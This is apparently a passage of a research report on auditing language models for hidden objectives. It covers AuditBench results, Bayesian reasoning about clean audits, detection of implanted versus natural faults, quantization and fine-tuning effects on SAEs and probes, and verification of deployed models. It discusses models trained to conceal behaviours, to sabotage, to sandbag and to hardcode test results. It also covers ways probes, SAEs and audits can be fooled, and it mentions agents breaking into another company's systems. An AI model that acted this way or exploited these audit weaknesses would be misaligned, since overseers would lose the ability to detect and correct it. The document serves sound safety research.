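Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without running an investigation. They gave the tools' output to a language model and checked whether the output contained evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well in this simpler test did not help the agent. The researchers call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three reasons for it.

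When the agent had a text completion tool without generated prompts, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. With the summaries of test conversations, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As a result, it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on these.

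The agent did not always form the right hypothesis, even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the format of programming competition problems, a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

People and automated summaries can overlook evidence in the same way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit, which examines outputs. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations across the models under audit. In its notes on single conversations, the agent almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but in its overall reports it identified only one of three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage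 the company's work. A researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

A developer who shows that an SAE contains a feature for a fault has not shown that an audit using that SAE would find the fault. The relevant sensitivity is that of the whole audit procedure, including the people or agents who read the feature's description and the time they have.

### What a clean result is worth

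Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden behaviour, and that the audit has a sensitivity of 47%, roughly the white-box average on AuditBench's easiest models. Assume also a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds 47 and misses 53. Of the other 900, the audit wrongly flags 45 and clears 855. A clean result therefore comes from 908 models, of which 53 have a hidden behaviour:

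53 / (53 + 855) ≈ 5.8%

In general, if π is the chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

chance after a clean result = π(1 − *s*) / (π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

The audit would need a sensitivity of about 91% to bring the chance below 1% from the same starting point. The table applies the formula to several AuditBench results, still with a 10% prior and an assumed false-positive rate of 5%.

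| Audit | Sensitivity | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary chat, easiest models | 40.2% | 6.5% |
| Average white-box tool, easiest models | 46.9% | 5.8% |
| Best black-box tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Best black-box tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |

Most of the reduction in the white-box row comes from the chat that accompanied the tools. Chat alone lowers the chance from 10% to 6.5%, and access to the internals lowers it by only another 0.7 points. Auditors who rely on SAE features should claim a smaller reduction than the white-box row shows, because that average includes activation oracles and steering, and SAEs did little better than chat.

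The result depends heavily on the prior, which is a judgement. The same clean result leaves about a 19% chance of a hidden behaviour if the prior is 30%, and about 0.6% if it is 1%. Whatever the prior, a clean result from this audit multiplies the odds of a hidden behaviour by (1 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.56. An auditor can report that factor and let whoever decides on the model choose the prior.

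Repeating the audit may help less than the average detection rate suggests. If every hidden behaviour has a 47% chance of detection in each run, four runs would miss only about 8% of them. But if the method always detects 47% of behaviours and never detects the rest, four runs would still miss 53%. AuditBench's results suggest that real audits fall between these extremes. Ordinary chat nearly always revealed the animal-welfare behaviour and almost never revealed the one about regulation, so more runs would mostly find the easy behaviours again. Using a different method would probably add more than repeating the first.

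### Whether AuditBench measures false positives

It does not. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the agent's instructions state that one is present, and the scoring does not penalize wrong guesses. The 5% in the calculation is an assumption.

Because the agent gets ten guesses, AuditBench's success rate is also not quite the sensitivity of a real audit. An agent that assumes there is something to find will probably list suspicions about a harmless model too, so a real audit needs a way to check each guess. If that check confirms 5% of wrong guesses, and errors are independent, an audit with ten guesses would flag about 40% of harmless models. With a sensitivity of 47%, a clean result would then lower the chance of a hidden behaviour only from 10% to 9%. For the audit to flag only 5% of harmless models, the check could confirm only about one in 200 wrong guesses. The check would also reject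 some correct guesses, which would lower the audit's sensitivity.

Some of AuditBench's successes could be luck, because a list of ten plausible faults may well include something as common as flattery. The scoring reduces this risk by rejecting vague guesses. Grading the guesses about one model against the behaviours of the others would also show how often guesses match by chance. Szablewski and colleagues ran a similar check on their own models and found that activation oracles' guesses very rarely matched by accident. A guess scored as wrong can also describe a real fault, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove faults that Llama already had.

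Two other games included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that hide their abilities. The auditors first classified one of five models correctly, flagging all three harmless ones, and later classified two of five correctly. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor, working with the automated agent, did better, identifying all three saboteurs and flagging neither of two harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, and nobody read their activations.

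Five models are also too few to establish the audit's sensitivity or its false-positive rate. If an audit finds the fault in all *n* faulty models, its sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence. Finding it in three out of three therefore shows only that the sensitivity is at least 37%. By the same reasoning, an audit that raises no false alarms on two harmless models could still have a false-positive rate of up to 78%.

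### Whether the results carry over to natural behaviours

Auditors of deployed models look for faults that nobody implanted. These may be harder to find in the activations than implanted ones, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen and colleagues, whose tools failed to improve predictions about edited prompts, suggest that such traces explain why the same tools had done well in auditing games. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, a related concept may be active even though nothing in the prompt mentions it, so the auditor only has to look for what doesn't belong. In the edited-prompt study, the causes didn't stand out because they were ordinary parts of the prompt, such as the names of a function's parameters.

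Szablewski and colleagues tested directly how much the training method matters. They trained small language models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. For each habit, they used several training methods and adjusted the training until the models showed the habit about equally often. They also checked that the habit rarely appeared outside its context, and excluded models from their main results if ordinary outputs revealed the habit.

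For most of the methods, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model. To imitate how a fault might arise naturally, they also built the habit into the data for one stage of a model's original training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. They also trained clean models on the replies of models that already had the habit, a procedure called distillation. The table shows how often an investigator who relied on an activation oracle identified the habit.

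| How the model acquired the habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, built into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

All these models behaved in much the same way, yet the success rate varied more than sevenfold. An auditor who tested the method only on the easier models would have badly overestimated how well it detects the same habit in the others. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a common way to make such models more realistic, did not reliably make the habit harder to find. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

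The most successful readings also generally compared the trained model with a version from before it learned the habit, which an auditor of a deployed model may not have. The habits were also trivial and the models tiny, and nobody has shown that the same differences appear in a frontier model. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from even earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, but they did not test this.

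Some evidence suggests that methods developed on implanted behaviours also work on natural ones. Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once, and it found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. The same agent found behaviours in Claude 4 models that nobody had implanted, including what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This agent reads outputs, so its success is not evidence that SAEs or NLAs work. Anthropic reports that its investigator agent, which has interpretability tools, also found notable behaviours in real models, but these discoveries don't show how many others it missed.

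Natural faults could also be easier to find in one respect, because AuditBench's models were specifically trained to deny their behaviour, whereas a fault that arises by accident may not be concealed. The evidence from the small models and from edited prompts still matters more for an audit that reads activations, because it concerns that kind of audit directly. Without evidence about natural faults, an auditor should treat a sensitivity measured on narrowly fine-tuned models as probably too high.

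### Running the test for a particular audit

AuditBench can help to compare tools, but its rates belong to one agent and one base model. To support an absence claim about another model, the developer or an independent group can run a game on copies of that model:

1. Choose behaviours of the kind that the absence claim rules out.
2. Implant each one by several methods. Include distillation from a model trained with DPO, which is cheap, and training built into the original process where the developer can afford it.
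3. Check that the copies show the behaviour about equally often, and rarely outside its intended context.
4. Add copies without any hidden behaviour. Fine-tune some of them on harmless data, so that the auditors can't simply look for signs of fine-tuning.
5. Give the copies to auditors who don't know which are which, with the same description, tools and time as in the real audit.
6. Fix in advance what counts as finding the behaviour, and report both error rates separately for each training method.

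The number of test models limits what the game can establish. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 91%, the auditors would have to find the fault in 32 out of 32 models. To show that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, they would have to clear 59 out of 59 harmless ones. After a single miss or false alarm, they would need more models to support the same claim. The models should also have different behaviours, because models that share a behaviour are not independent tests. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so even an auditor who found all 14 could claim only that sensitivity is at least about 81% for behaviours of that kind.

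The training methods will probably give different results, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of them produces faults most like those of future frontier models. An auditor who claims that a fault is absent should therefore use the lowest sensitivity among the methods, unless there is good reason to think the fault would arise in a way that is easier to detect.

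## Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

An audit's findings apply to the model the auditor examined, which may not be the one people use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an API provider could cut costs without customers noticing: switching to a smaller model, lowering the numerical precision, skipping layers, shortening the context or the reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Ordinary updates can also make the deployed model differ from the audited one, without any intent to deceive.

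### What can differ

How much of the audit the auditor must repeat depends on what has changed:

| Difference | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Different model | The whole audit, with a description fitted to the new model |
| Fine-tuning | Fidelity, probe thresholds and the tests behind each finding; for an absence claim, the search itself |
| Numerical precision | Fidelity, probe thresholds and the features behind each finding |
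| System prompt | Readings and behavioural tests, with the new prompt in place |
| Tools | Readings and behavioural tests on sessions that use the new tools, and fidelity on the tools' output |
| Filters | Tests of what reaches the user, and the readings if the model can tell that a filter blocked it |
| User inputs | Fidelity on a sample of the new inputs, including the largest errors, and any absence claim that relied on the old ones |

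In the last four rows the weights stay the same, so the auditor doesn't have to fit a new SAE or NLA, but the old fidelity figures may not hold for the new text. Fine-tuning and changes in precision alter the weights, and researchers have measured how well a description of the old version works on the new one.

### After a change in precision

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran one SAE on Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the weights, using the same 500,000 tokens each time. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two runs correlated above 0.9. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's loss in nats, so lower is better.

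| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than the original, yet almost a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. At 6 bits, every feature that failed the test still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded these features without destroying them. Only 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak activations passed the test at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. An auditor can therefore learn a lot by checking only the features that a finding relies on.

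The percentages may not carry over to deployed systems, because Duan simulated simple rounding and providers often use methods that round more carefully. The model's perplexity before any rounding was also suspiciously high, at 46 even with long passages. Delisle and Tan reported a loss of 3.107 nats for the same model on Wikipedia text, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 22.

### After fine-tuning

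Probes usually keep working after a model is quantized but often become less accurate after it is fine-tuned. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open chat models and applied them unchanged to modified versions. The probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of cases after quantization, 43% after LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights), and 54% after LoRA on a quantized model. Across all the updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

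Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations. A repair that takes less work is to map the new activations back towards the old ones, using unlabelled texts that both versions have processed. In one set of tests, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, partly because the standard was lenient and counted recovering half of the lost AUROC as a repair.

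A probe can stop working as intended even if its AUROC is stable, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at which the probe raises an alarm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that their probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both probes and thresholds fixed while the model changed. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

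The one large drop is more worrying for an audit. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts caught by the probe fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An auditor counting alarms would have seen far fewer on the newer version and might have concluded that there was less to find.

Average scores can hide similar problems in SAEs. *DLM-Scope* reports that SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, worked about as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version, except at the deepest layer. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found similar losses for base and chat-tuned SAEs on a Gemma chat model. But the base SAEs reconstructed the direction associated with refusals with a cosine similarity of only 0.86 (about 31 degrees off), against 0.98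 (about 11 degrees) for the chat-tuned SAEs. An auditor who studies refusals should measure fidelity along that direction as well as the overall increase in loss when SAE reconstructions replace the model's activations.

An auditor who reuses an NLA after fine-tuning also has to measure its fidelity again, because the evidence that NLAs transfer well is only informal.

### Hashes and secure hardware

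A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. Calculating a hash takes very little computation, so an auditor should record the hashes of the weights, the configuration, the system prompt and the description. A matching hash shows that the developer still has the audited file, but not that this file produced the replies customers receive.

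Secure hardware can let outsiders confirm that the running model is the audited one without seeing its weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that issues a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software it is running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which a server with public source code runs in a TEE and hashes the weights it has loaded. The attestation covers the server and the hash, and a certificate links the hash to the audit's results. The certificate can hold results in any format, so it could include fidelity figures.

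*Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the audit inside secure hardware. Its prototype was slow because it ran on CPUs, and a GPU version might still take about five times as long as an unprotected audit. The prototype could hold only a quantized model, so its results might not apply to the full-precision original.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as currently the only pragmatic way to protect language models while they run. But TEEs require the provider's cooperation, and outsiders must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Song adds that the approach depends on particular confidential-computing GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

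### Comparing outputs

Without such hardware, an outsider can compare the deployed system's replies with those of the audited model. This comparison is better at detecting a different model than a modified version of the audited one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell four models' text from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. A statistical test on the distribution of replies detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Log-probabilities, the model's scores for each token, gave stronger evidence, but several providers did not disclose them.

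The test becomes harder if the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries an auditor needs:

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that the test flags a substituted reply, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. If ε is 10%, *q* is 30% and δ is 5%, the auditor needs about 100 queries. The test also flags about 5% of genuine replies, so it is useful only if *q* is clearly above 5%. In the paper's results for a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, *q* depended on the model and the prompts.

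An auditor who has had access to the model can prepare for this by saving its log-probabilities on a set of prompts. These prompts should stay private, because a provider could recognise known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues point out. Even a perfect match in average quality would not show that the SAE still fits, as the results for Gemma-2-2B at 7 bits illustrate.

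### Proofs of computation

A provider can also prove cryptographically that particular weights produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and then sends the reply with a proof that anyone can check. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs of inference has been computing time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, and judges such proofs impractical for production. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an entire inference with the same model using another system, zkLLM. The paper's own lighter protocol commits to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and produces a 3.4 MB proof that takes 12 milliseconds to check. The proof reveals only the activations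 along one path through the network, so each check covers a small part of the computation.

Full proofs have become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. This still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Once the provider has committed to its replies, an auditor can save money by requesting proofs for only a random sample of them. If a provider uses another model for 5% of requests, 59 random proofs, costing less than $4 in total at Sable's price, would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one case.

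Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights, so Sable suits open models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, at roughly 111 tokens per second on one GPU. But it covers only 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks a single output token.

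Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. In Sable, the integer version's most probable token matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. A provider who uses such proofs therefore has to serve the integer version, and the auditor has to audit that version too, because an audit of the original would cover a different model from the one customers receive.

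Song avoids this problem by checking random parts of the ordinary floating-point computation, with a tolerance for rounding. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song replies that realistic ways of saving money, such as using a cheaper model for the whole reply, would exceed that limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the computation would take about 6.6 times as many samples, and proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

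### Findings that expire

Identity checks are most useful when the audit report states which changes would invalidate its findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that every certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model. Under their proposal, if a condition fails, the certification should be downgraded automatically until an auditor has reviewed the change. They argue that a conclusion can otherwise become misleading within days or weeks, while people continue to rely on it.

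They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, new releases and incidents as they happen, and the API's behaviour continuously. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

Deciding which changes should cancel an audit is difficult, because if every small update did, findings would rarely stay valid long enough to be useful. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. As a starting point for interpretability-based audits, the evidence on probes and SAEs suggests that any fine-tuning should suspend a finding until the auditor has measured fidelity and thresholds again, but that a change to 8-bit weights may need only a check of the relevant features.

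Some of this can run automatically. Shire and Kim estimate how an update affects a probe's false-positive rate from its scores on a stored set of harmless prompts:

estimated ratio = *Q*((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁) / *Q*((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)

*T* is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. *Q*(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, if *T* is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean before the update, *Q* is 1%. An update that raises the mean by 0.3 standard deviations increases *Q* to about 2.1%, which triggers the alarm.

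Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of them. The check also cleared 90% of the remaining cases. Because it uses only harmless prompts, the auditor still needs labelled harmful prompts to test whether the probe detects them.

### Explanations that look clean when the model is not

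Even with the right model, an explanation can mislead if it relies on inputs that hardly ever occur. Huang and Hooker, in an article for the Wharton School, describe an example from insurance pricing, based on research they published with Xin in 2025. Insurers often use partial dependence plots to show how a model's predictions vary with one characteristic, such as age. For each age *a*, the plot assigns that age to all *n* customers, keeps their other details *x*ᵢ unchanged, and averages the model's predictions *f*:

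PD(*a*) = (1/*n*) × sum of *f*(*a*, *x*ᵢ) over all customers

Some of the resulting customers are implausible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. Suppose half of the real customers are young beginners, with predicted costs of 800, and half are older, experienced drivers, with predicted costs of 500. If the model predicts 200 for the impossible 20-year-old, the plot shows an average of 500 for young drivers. If it predicts 500 for an older beginner, the plot also shows 500 for older drivers. The line is therefore flat, although the model predicts costs 300 higher for real young customers than for real older ones. Someone who looked only at the plot would miss this difference and so would not ask whether it is fair.

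The researchers modified a modern pricing model that predicts insurance claims so that its plot looked neutral on age, while its predictions for real policyholders barely changed. Huang and Hooker recommend that organisations find out which inputs an explanation tool uses, compare the model's actual outputs for defined groups of real customers, treat plots as signals instead of proof, and employ people who can challenge them. In the example, comparing average predictions for real young and older customers would reveal the age difference that the plot hid.

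Auditors of language models face the same risk when they rely only on artificial prompts or on zero ablation.

Research on deliberately misleading explanations, including *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), indicates that a tampered description can keep nearly normal quality scores. The auditor should therefore choose the test data, preferably by sampling real sessions after the developer has finalized the model and the description. The auditor should also fit a separate SAE or NLA to the model's raw activations and check whether it leads to the same conclusions. A new random seed alone can change individual features, so differences between them are not evidence of tampering. But if the auditor's description shows a clear sign of a fault and the developer's does not, the auditor should reject the absence claim until further tests explain the difference.

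## Who verifies the audit, and with what access

Refitting a description or sampling real sessions requires things that only the developer has, such as the model's activations and usage logs. An outside verifier can therefore check an audit only as far as the developer allows. A verifier who has only the audit report can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is correct.

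### What the verifier should redo

Refitting the description protects against selective reporting. A developer could train ten SAEs and present the one that shows no sign of a fault, and readers of the report would not know about the other nine. If the verifier trains an SAE from a new seed, the developer cannot select the result. An NLA takes more compute to train, so the verifier may have to retest the developer's version instead.

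The verifier should also decide which held-out data to use. If privacy rules keep the verifier from reading customers' sessions, the developer can fix a complete list of sessions and give the verifier its hash. The verifier then supplies a random seed that determines which sessions enter the test, so the developer can't pick easy ones even though it runs the test.

A developer may have tried an intervention with several strengths or replacement values and reported only the one that worked. The verifier should therefore write down the settings it will use before rerunning the experiment, and choose new random controls.

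For an absence claim, the verifier should also prepare the altered models used to test the developer's audit team. If the developer prepares them, people on the team may already know which behaviours to look for.

### The access each step needs

Grey-box access falls between black-box access (outputs only) and white-box access (all weights and activations), and might cover the activations at one layer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outputs alone are not enough.

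*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs show how the system would behave in practice, the same tests work on any model, and the developer risks less than with stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than that. An interpretability-based audit always does, because nobody can check a statement about activations without access to them.

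| Check | What the verifier does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about behaviour | Edits prompts and compares the replies with what the explanation predicts | Prompts and outputs |
| Identity of the deployed model | Compares hashes, and log-probabilities on private prompts | The hash of the audited weights, and log-probabilities from both models |
| Readings | Runs the description on transcripts of the verifier's choice | The description, and activations at the layer it covers |
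| Fidelity | Replaces activations with reconstructions on new text | The same, plus the ability to overwrite activations and read all next-token probabilities |
| Interventions | Changes the component that the explanation names, then random ones | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
| Refitting an SAE | Trains a new one from a different seed | Activations for millions of tokens or more |
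| Refitting an NLA | Trains a new verbalizer and reconstructor | The weights, because both parts start as copies of the model |
| Known faults | Trains faults into copies of the model | Fine-tuning, and earlier checkpoints for faults built into the original training |

The verifier can do much of this without the weights leaving the company. The developer can run the model and send the verifier only the activations, although these files can be very large. Delisle and Tan trained their small research SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on 5 million tokens with 3,584 numbers each, or about 36 gigabytes at two bytes per number. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens for its GPT-4 SAE, which would take up about 287 terabytes with activations of the same size per token. For large descriptions, the verifier will probably have to work on the developer's own computers.

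That could let the developer watch the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which auditors can run experiments without the company observing or influencing them. They cite OpenMined's PySyft framework, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried on secure hardware, but only with small systems not in production. For documents too sensitive to send out, they suggest monitored company laptops or supervised work on site.

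### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels rank outside audits of frontier developers by how much confidence they can provide.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Reliance on the developer's word | Rough cost |
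|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning and log-probabilities | Heavy: the auditor takes most statements at face value | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, and samples of training and testing logs | Partial: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but the auditor assumes no active deception | $1 million or more |
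| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and the training data | Little: the auditor verifies every important claim, but assumes that the monitoring works | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Almost none: the audit is designed to catch a company that tries to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

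An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could miss deliberate concealment and abilities that take skill to draw out. AAL-2 auditors might report that they reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They could detect sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but probably not sophisticated fraud or a secret training run.

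An AAL-3 audit could establish that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. But when the stakes are very high, someone who believed the company would exploit any chance to deceive its auditors would still not rely on the audit. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, including verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates.

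### Where an interpretability-based audit belongs

An audit that reads activations can still rank at a low assurance level. If a developer sends a verifier 50 NLA texts that show no sign of a hidden objective, the verifier has to trust that the developer chose them fairly and produced them correctly, so the texts are AAL-1 evidence even though they describe the model's internals. The same kind of text becomes direct evidence, as AAL-2 requires, if the verifier chooses the transcripts, produces the readings and measures their fidelity.

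Brundage and colleagues' list of methods is consistent with this placement. At AAL-2, auditors use model internals to look for behaviours that are hard to detect, such as sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Comprehensive interpretability research on the company's models first appears at AAL-3. For now, therefore, an outsider's interpretability-based audit can reach AAL-2 at most.

Even then, a hidden-objective audit would be only part of an AAL-2 audit, which also examines how the company makes decisions. A developer may run several versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so a hidden-objective audit of one released model doesn't support a claim about the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for treating the best-behaved system as representative of the rest.

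Assuming no active deception at AAL-2 is particularly risky here because a tampered SAE can keep nearly normal quality scores. Refitting the SAE removes the risk of tampering with it, but the verifier still has to trust that the activations came from the right model, unless secure hardware confirms it.

Brundage and colleagues define the levels without a fidelity threshold or a required sensitivity, so two AAL-2 audits could use SAEs that raise the model's loss by 0.1 nat and 1 nat, respectively, when their reconstructions are spliced in. The audit report therefore has to give its own thresholds alongside the level, and the verifier should agree on them with the developer before anyone sees the results.

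### What accords, laws and standards ask for

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR adds that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

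Brundage and colleagues classify hidden objectives as unintended system behaviour. They judge that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers this category fully, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover it only in part. A text can cover a risk without specifying how to measure it, so if a developer cites a law or standard in support of an interpretability finding, the verifier should ask which passage concerns model internals and what number, if any, it sets. If it sets none, the threshold is the auditor's own choice, and the report should present it as such.

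Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports have to include. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about conflicts of interest and how an evaluation was done. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model, but that it received four.

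Four days might be enough to measure fidelity on new text if the tools already work, but nobody could train dozens of model copies with known faults and have a team audit them in that time. The verifier should ask for those copies well before the release date and then confirm that the results still apply to the final version.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Demands for longer access became prominent in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

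Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

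METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of the model's architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. The exception for architecture could matter in an interpretability-based audit, because a useful fidelity report states which layer the SAE covers and how many numbers each activation contains. A developer could regard both as architectural details. Before the work starts, the verifier should settle which of these figures the public report may include.

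### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months, with two public reports; OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical obstacles |
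| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | Results mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

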